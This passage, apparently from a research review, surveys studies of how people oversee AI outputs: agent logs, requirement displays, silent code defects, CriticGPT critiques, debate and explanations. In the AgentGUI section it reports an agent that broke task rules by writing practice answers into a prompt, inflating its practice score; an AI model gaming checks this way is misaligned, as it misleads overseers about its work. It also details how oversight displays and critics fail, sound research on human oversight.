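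Many people looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the log only if the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Everyone had the same log, so this study can't show whether the log made people better or worse at catching mistakes.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays and tested them on finished runs:

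- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a written justification of the answer with citations, which opened the relevant screenshots;
- a list of requirements and assumptions.

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. If the user asked for a Friday train, for example, the agent must have searched for Friday trains. The list showed a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but the user did not specify, such as buying a museum membership that doesn't cover guests.

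The researchers made all the displays by hand, and the full log was always available as well. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. These are the results, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Display | Wrong results spotted | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
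| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People spotted the most wrong results with the list, without rejecting more correct ones. But each display had its own three tasks, so the mistakes shown with the list may have been easier to find. The gap between the list and the flowchart is also only six judgments. People spent longer with the list and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the list's advantage may have come from reading the log.

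People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another saw supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

The aquarium task shows why this is a poor test. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting the cost of the passes is the right method, and a flowchart of the run would show those steps. The mistake is in one of the numbers. A sensible plan is some evidence that an answer is right, but a capable agent will usually have a sensible plan even when it makes a mistake carrying it out.

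Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a log detailed enough to reveal a mistake is too long to read comfortably, while a summary of the process can hide mistakes in individual steps. On average, participants liked the full log least, but those who also ranked the displays for checking answers put it first. Several people found the list of requirements confusing because it left out the process, so they couldn't see how the agent had got from one point to the next.

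### Linking the requirements to the log

In their final study, the researchers tried to solve this by connecting the list to the log. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if it was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the standard log and four with the new display. Half of the results in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays. Participants could search the web, had about five minutes per task, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

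| | Standard log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong results spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when spotting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when spotting a wrong result | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People spotted mistakes about 15% faster with the new display but did not spot more of them. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people rejected with the standard log but accepted with the new display. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes people spotted, but its averages are precise enough to calculate the number.

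The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard log, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. A company that asked for a second opinion on low-confidence approvals could therefore have caught some of the missed mistakes with the standard log, but not with the new display. Confidence when accepting wrong results rose by 0.85 standard deviations, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88) because there were only 11 missed mistakes per display.

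The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Users can mistake such a tick for the result of an independent check. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different display. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that an agent's answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. It highlights the relevant parts, and users can change a filter or correct a search on the page itself. The test involved 14 people and eight answers, four of which were wrong. The comparison display had ordinary links to the agent's sources, and both displays included the step-by-step log.

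People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it (p < 0.001). Participants' confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it (p < 0.001). When the agent was wrong, participants corrected its answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). In both studies, people became more confident without clearly catching more mistakes, though neither study was large enough to rule out a useful improvement in error detection.

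### Understanding a log and catching an error

A display can make a log much easier to understand without helping anyone judge the agent's work. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly eight people could find facts in the logs of research agents. The AgentGUI display separates an agent's reasoning, actions and files, and shows how long it spent on each part of the task. They compared it with a standard dashboard that arranged the same kinds of information differently.

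People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), though one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. Both tools showed much the same amount of information, so the layout seems to have caused the difference.

The questions covered things like the agent's activity, timing and files, but did not measure whether people could tell good work from bad. In one of the four runs, the agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. It broke the task's rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the test. Someone could correctly report which files the agent had changed, and when, without realising that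 the practice score was meaningless.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and error detection. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review office tasks that an agent had finished, such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. Everyone saw the request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In half of the sessions, people could also open a graph of the run, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun steps.

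People recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78% without it. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the graph and 57% without it. In 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, they correctly judged that the agent had not completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 without it (p < 0.05).

This looks inconsistent with the poor results for flowcharts in the web-agent study. But the people without a graph had only a progress checklist and the output, while everyone in the web-agent study could read a full log. The graph also gave access to the details of each step. Its benefit seems to have depended on the kind of mistake:

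| Mistake | Spotted without graph | Spotted with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books not saved to a separate sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Fictional place in a CV treated as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense. A graph can show that a branch is missing or leads to the wrong place, but not that a place is fictional, because the step that checks the candidate's location looks the same whether its conclusion is true or false. The estimated ticket price in the aquarium task was also a mistake that a graph can't show.

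People judged the run correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared different sources, such as the output and the request, and in 5 of the other 23. But more careful people may simply have been more likely to make such comparisons. Every run contained a mistake, so Wu and colleagues could not measure false alarms. If the graph merely made people more suspicious, that would also have raised their scores.

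### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read it, so they can check it more directly than they could from a log. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers who each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail in another two, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests.

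The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Even so, they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had usually done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got:

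| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. The most common failure was to check something irrelevant to the defect. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

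The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Skill also mattered, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first (p = 0.009). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

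An obvious failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 result.

The experiment did not compare displays, so it can't show whether a log would have helped. A log would have shown which tests the agent ran, but a programmer would still have had to notice that none involved a refund.

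### How developers review agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers rarely read action logs or reasoning traces while an agent was working, and when they did, they mostly skimmed them. They did most of their checking afterwards, and they described four shortcuts:

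- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to check its work.

The experiments show how the first two can fail. The web agent made mistakes while following sensible plans, and the silent defects passed every automatic test. An example of the fourth is a developer who released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought "they looked legit".

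Developers take these shortcuts partly because they use agents to save time, and reading everything an agent did would use up much of the time saved. When they ask an agent to fix one problem, they may also have to review all the code again, because the agent can change other parts. Some reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

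Interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks when working on production software, often taking about a minute or less. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is why the developers often didn't need to watch the agent. A run that lasts hours produces far more to review, and a developer who looks only at the plan and the test results will miss more of what happened.

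## Critiques and debates for people judging model output

An overseer checking a long log or a difficult answer may not know where to look for a mistake. One remedy is a critique, in which a second model lists faults in the first model's work. Another is a debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person chooses between them. Researchers developed both for scalable oversight, and both give people reasons to reject an output, as the arguments for and against an exam answer did.

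### Training a critic

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a model trained to find faults in summaries. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained it to write similar critiques. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The model also learned to predict whether people would find a critique valid and helpful.

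This method works only if people can find the faults themselves. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reduced this problem by planting the faults. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code, in four steps:

1. Contractors put a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code.
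3. Another model learned to predict their ratings.
4. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

A contractor who planted a bug can tell whether a critique mentions it, even if she would never have found it in someone else's code. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler.

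When CriticGPT reviews new code, a program searches through 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + k × number of comments.

Raising k produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help people most.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some people also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, and could adopt one with a click. For some of the summaries, a writer had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. The writer later checked whether people had found it and which of their criticisms were valid:

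| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques helped people find many more of the planted flaws, probably not by chance (p ≈ 0.01, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors). People took about as long as they did without help. But the share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed (71% compared with 73%), so they made more false criticisms as well as more valid ones.

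All of these summaries had a flaw, so the results can't show how often critiques would lead people to reject a sound one. When people judged summaries written by the model, they found fault with 78% if they saw critiques and 54% if they didn't. Some of that increase may come from people criticising sound summaries. The researchers made the model write a critique even when an answer was perfect, so getting a critique didn't mean that something was wrong.

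### Code review with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, which they could run.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone, as did ordinary ChatGPT. With bugs that had occurred naturally, the three sources compared as follows:

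| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone but did not catch more bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, and the teams were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT missed.

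The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of these reviews marked the answer down substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of the answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. This gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find flaws, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and these may have been worse than average. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

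As in the summary experiment, all the code in the main comparison had a known bug, so the comparison doesn't measure the rate of false alarms on correct code. The code samples were also short, and an agent's changes to a large program would be much harder to review.

### What a critique leaves out

An overseer who reads a critique may check only the problems it lists. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which developers who saw ChatGPT's review before writing their own found barely any planted faults that it had not listed. ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted faults on average, and developers with its help found no more of them than developers working alone. A summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that ChatGPT's help led developers to find more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

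A simple formula shows how a critique could help people confirm faults without raising the total they find. Let a be the share of faults that the critique lists, b the chance that the overseer confirms a listed fault, and q the chance that she finds an unlisted one. Then

error detection = a × b + (1 − a) × q.

Suppose an overseer finds 40% of faults on her own. A critic lists 45% of the faults, and she confirms 90% of those. If she searches for the rest as carefully as before, she catches 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4, or about 63% of all faults. If she mostly stops searching and finds only 5% of the faults the critic missed, she catches about 43%, hardly more than the 40% she caught alone.

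Where a critic looks for flaws also matters. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest language models draw most of their criticisms of research papers from the appendix. The study didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, but even correct ones could lead a reviewer to neglect the main argument.

Some researchers deliberately limit what people review. For *Counsel* (2026), a collection of judgments about AI critics, people reviewed only the agent runs in which a critic had flagged an error. This saved a great deal of work and was enough to show whether the critics' complaints were right. It could not reveal mistakes in the other runs, which an overseer working this way would never see.

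False alarms take up time even when people recognise them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments but reported that some were faulty or irrelevant, and the requests took longer to close on average.

Overseers who share one critique may also judge less independently. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper based on the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial was too small to show whether the critique made the ratings more accurate or only more similar.

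### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. It relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one debater misrepresents the evidence, the other has a reason to point it out, and the judge only has to follow the exchange.

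Researchers usually test debate with questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The debaters read the story but the judge doesn't, to imitate an overseer who knows less than the AI. Each debater defends one of two answers and can quote short passages, which software verifies for the judge. Some experiments also include a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

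The earliest of these experiments with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to make one argument for each answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a counter-argument for each side.

Later experiments had better results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly university debaters, and also tried GPT-4 in the same role. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. These are the judges' results:

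| Experiment | Debaters | What judges could read of the story | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | People | Full text for 90 seconds, with quotations marked | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | People | Full text for up to five minutes, with quotations marked | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
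| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% (single adviser) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60% (no help), 78% (single adviser) | 88% |

The ranges in the first row cover different kinds of question. In the second row, judges could also decline to answer. When the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to decline unless they were sure, the arguments made no difference to how often the judges were wrong.

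### Why some debates helped

The quotations could explain much of the split. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group saw the same quotations as people who read the arguments, so the comparison isolates the effect of the arguments. The quotations themselves helped, as people got 62% to 70% of questions right with only the text and 90 seconds, and 72% to 74% when they also had the quotations. Khan's unaided judges saw no part of the story, so the rise from 60% to 88% includes whatever they learned from the quotations. Fact-checkers also did better with quoted evidence than with an AI's reasoning.

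Khan's debates also beat a single adviser, as did the human debates in Michael's experiment (p = 0.04). Quotations alone don't explain these results, because single advisers could quote too, and in Michael's experiment they quoted more text per round than debaters did. A more likely reason is that a single adviser can leave out the passage that matters, whereas in a debate the opponent can supply it. In 52% of the wrong judgments that followed human advice, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

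Debate works only if the opponent is good enough. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom responded well to the other side. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it was the only adviser and defended the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the adviser was human. Debate therefore had less room to improve on a single GPT-4 adviser. Even in Khan's debates, the most common reason for a wrong judgment was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer.

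Judges in the 90-second experiment usually answered in under a minute, so rushing may explain some of the early null results. But the arguments still didn't help in the second experiment, where Parrish and colleagues selected the better judges and gave them five minutes.

It is also unclear whether longer exchanges help judges. Khan's judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on debates about code and logic judged by AI models, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. It recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique to verify the answer or just trusts the critic.

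Other experiments with AI judges also suggest that access to hidden evidence matters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate did better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks were mixed.

### Disputed claims and unfamiliar technology

Overseers often start with an opinion, unlike judges of a science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that defended a randomly chosen side. The models had reference sources to cite.

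The published counts allow the single adviser's results to be split by whether it was right:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, defending the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, defending the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser had much the same effect as a written rationale in other experiments. When agreement with the adviser is counted as acceptance, sensitivity rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, while response bias went from about zero to −0.66, which means people mostly became more willing to agree. Debate avoided this because both answers had an advocate.

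The adviser was wrong about half the time, far more often than most AI systems people use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make this comparison artificially weak. If the rates in the table held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce more correct judgments than debate, though people would still accept most of its mistakes.

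Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. The single adviser raised it by five points among sceptics but lowered it by about seven among people with mainstream views, so debate's advantage over the single adviser was clear only in the mainstream group.

A larger and more recent experiment is less encouraging than its headline result suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant judged one claim with two possible answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claim for three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn and with no hidden source text to quote from.

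Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. However, the debate group started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved, to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance could explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy (p ≈ 0.24, by a rough calculation).

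The final accuracy of 57.6% is also well below the 88% in Khan's experiment. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect this result if debate works best when judges can see verified evidence.

Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues took confidence-weighted votes among small groups of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). Discussing the debate with other people gave no further benefit. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

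It is uncertain whether the truth will keep its advantage as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, and suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI improves. Khan and colleagues found the reverse in debates with an AI judge, where more persuasive debaters gained more from having the right answer and the judge became more accurate. With single advisers, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

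Khan's debaters each had an opponent and verified quotations from the story, which may be why persuasion helped judges reach the right answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell.

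## Which causes fit all the cases

A cause that explains one case may fail on the next. This table compares people who saw each format with people who did the same task without it:

| Case | Format | Participants | Effect on wrong outputs | Effect on right outputs | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Model weights | 3,800 lay people | Corrected less in three of four experiments | No consistent change | Preregistered and large, but only three odd apartments |
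| Dog-breed models | Heatmaps or concept scores | 200 people, half with some modelling experience | Faulty model rated 3 instead of 4 out of 5 | No change | Had a comparison group, but rated few models |
| Respiratory failure | Heatmaps | 457 clinicians | No clear change | No clear change | Randomised, with deliberately obvious faults |
| Beer reviews | Highlighted words | About 100 lay people per group | Accepted more | Accepted more | Large, but no significance test for this split |
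| Large mazes | Drawn route | 340 lay people | Accepted far fewer (27%, not 67%) | Overall accuracy rose | Repeated, but with one kind of puzzle |
| Chatbot sentences | Quoted evidence | Lay raters | No clear change | Accepted more (79%, not 71%) | Separate groups; benefit may be chance |
| Chatbot sentences | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Lay raters | Caught fewer (about 45%, not 62%) | Accepted more (86%, not 71%) | Separate groups; harm recurred when raters could earn a bonus |
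| Exam problems | Full reasoning trace | 50 high-school graduates | No change | Accepted more (75%, not 60%) | Randomised but very small |
| Factual questions | Links to sources | 308 lay people | Accepted fewer (68%, not 78%) | Accepted more (73%, not 67%) | Preregistered, with unusually misleading questions |
| Web agent's results | Requirements linked to the log | 12 technology workers | No change | Accepted two more of 24 | Balanced but tiny |
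| Summaries | A model's critiques | Human reviewers | Found more planted flaws (45%, not 27%) | Not tested | Every summary had a flaw |

Most formats either increased the number of right outputs people accepted or didn't change it. People accepted more wrong outputs in some cases and fewer in others, so a good explanation has to cover the benefits as well as the harm.

### Overload

If overload is the cause, longer displays should make people miss more mistakes than short ones do, and people should report more effort. They should also get worse at judging correct outputs, because they have less attention for every judgment.

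The apartment experiments give this some support, because a warning about the odd layouts shrank or closed the gap. But the amount of information does not predict harm well across the cases. Fact-checkers who saw nearly 1,900 words of Wikipedia judged more claims correctly than people who saw none. A full reasoning trace improved sensitivity on exam answers at least as much as a short rationale did. Even in the apartment experiments, showing eight weights did not clearly hurt error correction more than showing two.

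Few of these studies measured overload directly, which would require recording error detection together with mental effort, eye movements or performance on a competing task. The apartment researchers recorded none of these. The people who rated raw reasoning traces as mentally demanding were not looking for errors in them. Overload is therefore often inferred from a bad result.

The best evidence that an extra display can distract people comes from a nuclear control room experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, described in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). Licensed operators monitored automation that was starting up a simulated plant. When separate screens showed what the automation was doing, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant but did not report a higher workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues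 suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention. If so, extra displays can distract people without making them feel overloaded, and a workload questionnaire would miss the problem.

Overload may matter more when people supervise AI agents for hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce material faster than people can review it, and that repeated requests for approval make users stop paying close attention. This is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that draws on earlier research and includes no new test.

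### Anchoring

Anchoring pulls people towards an answer they have already seen, so people who give their own answer first should be less affected. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which people priced every apartment before they saw a model and the visible weights did no clear harm. Anchoring also fits the finding that people who saw two candidate answers tended to favour the first.

The debate experiment on COVID-19 is harder to explain this way. Participants gave their own judgments before talking to a single AI adviser, but their accuracy fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser defended the wrong answer.

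Anchoring on the output alone also can't explain why a format makes a difference, because people usually see the same output with or without the format. The format would have to strengthen the anchor or supply another one. Guessing the model's price could have done this in the early apartment experiments, but the harm remained without the guessing step.

### Persuasion by plausible reasons

A persuasive argument should make people accept more outputs whether they are right or wrong. In signal detection terms, c should fall while d′ stays about the same. These rough changes come from the published averages:

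| What researchers added | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, to a label on a tutor's praise | About 0 | −0.18 |
| ChatGPT's explanation, to Wikipedia passages | About 0 | −0.30 |
| Reasoning and a verdict, to quoted evidence | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| An explanation, to an imaginary AI's answer | +0.16 | −0.25 |
| A one-sided rationale, to an exam answer | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| A full reasoning trace, to an exam answer | +0.41 | −0.21 |
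| Quoted evidence, to a chatbot's sentence | +0.32 | −0.09 |
| Links, to an imaginary AI's answer | +0.48 | +0.06 |

All six additions that contained an argument or reasoning made people readier to accept answers, while quotations and links had little effect on this. The changes in d′ vary much more, and several come from groups too small to give reliable results. Still, one would expect the contrast in acceptance if arguments persuade people and sources help them check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which fits this account.

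Persuasion doesn't explain the apartment results. A list of weights isn't an argument for a particular price, and people who saw the weights did not consistently follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. Explanations also don't always persuade people, since they did not increase over-reliance in the more recent fact-checking study.

### Costly checking

If people check only when it seems worth the effort, larger rewards and formats that make mistakes easy to see should both help. Both did help in the maze tasks. Links also helped with factual questions, although most people never opened one.

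But fact-checkers who were offered a bonus still followed the AI's reasoning and verdict. The pneumonia case is also hard to explain this way. Noticing heatmap colour over a bone takes seconds, yet clinicians kept following the biased model. Working out what the colour meant may have taken more effort.

Costly checking also can't explain harm on its own, because people could simply ignore a format that was too much trouble to use.

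### Misplaced confidence

A format can make people feel they have understood or checked an output when they haven't. If this feeling causes missed errors, people should be more confident with the formats where they catch fewer errors.

The results for the web agent support only half of this. People who saw the requirements linked to the log became more confident in the wrong results they accepted, but they caught as many wrong results as before. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights raised people's confidence in it in the first experiment but not the second, but the harm appeared in both. When 28 clinicians saw more detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses, their accuracy fell but their trust did not change.

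Research on older kinds of automation suggests why people's confidence can fail to match their behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a simulated ship with an imperfect decision aid. The students' stated trust in the aid correlated only weakly with how often they followed it. The paper also describes a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which people who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more. Changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

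No single cause fits the whole table, but persuasion and the effort of checking together account for most of the results with text. An argument makes an output seem more likely to be right, so checking seems less worthwhile, while a link or a quotation makes checking easier. These causes do not explain the apartment results, because nobody argued for the model's price and the formula had only two weights to check. Distraction or borrowing the model's rule fits those results better, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

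### What averages over many experiments hide

Pooling experiments can show whether explanations help in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

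People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

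Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and study other things, such as how to divide work between people and AI. That may be good advice for raising average performance, but explanations could still affect how well people catch errors. If an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 5 points when it is right but lower it by 20 points when it is wrong, overall accuracy stays the same. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show no effect, even though people miss many more of the AI's mistakes.

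The average also puts maze routes, word highlights and written arguments in one category. It mostly compares different experiments, and the ones with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. In the comparison with the better of person or AI, about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between results rather than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts what will happen with any particular screen.

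Some of that variation depends on how good people are at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, and the display was the same. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

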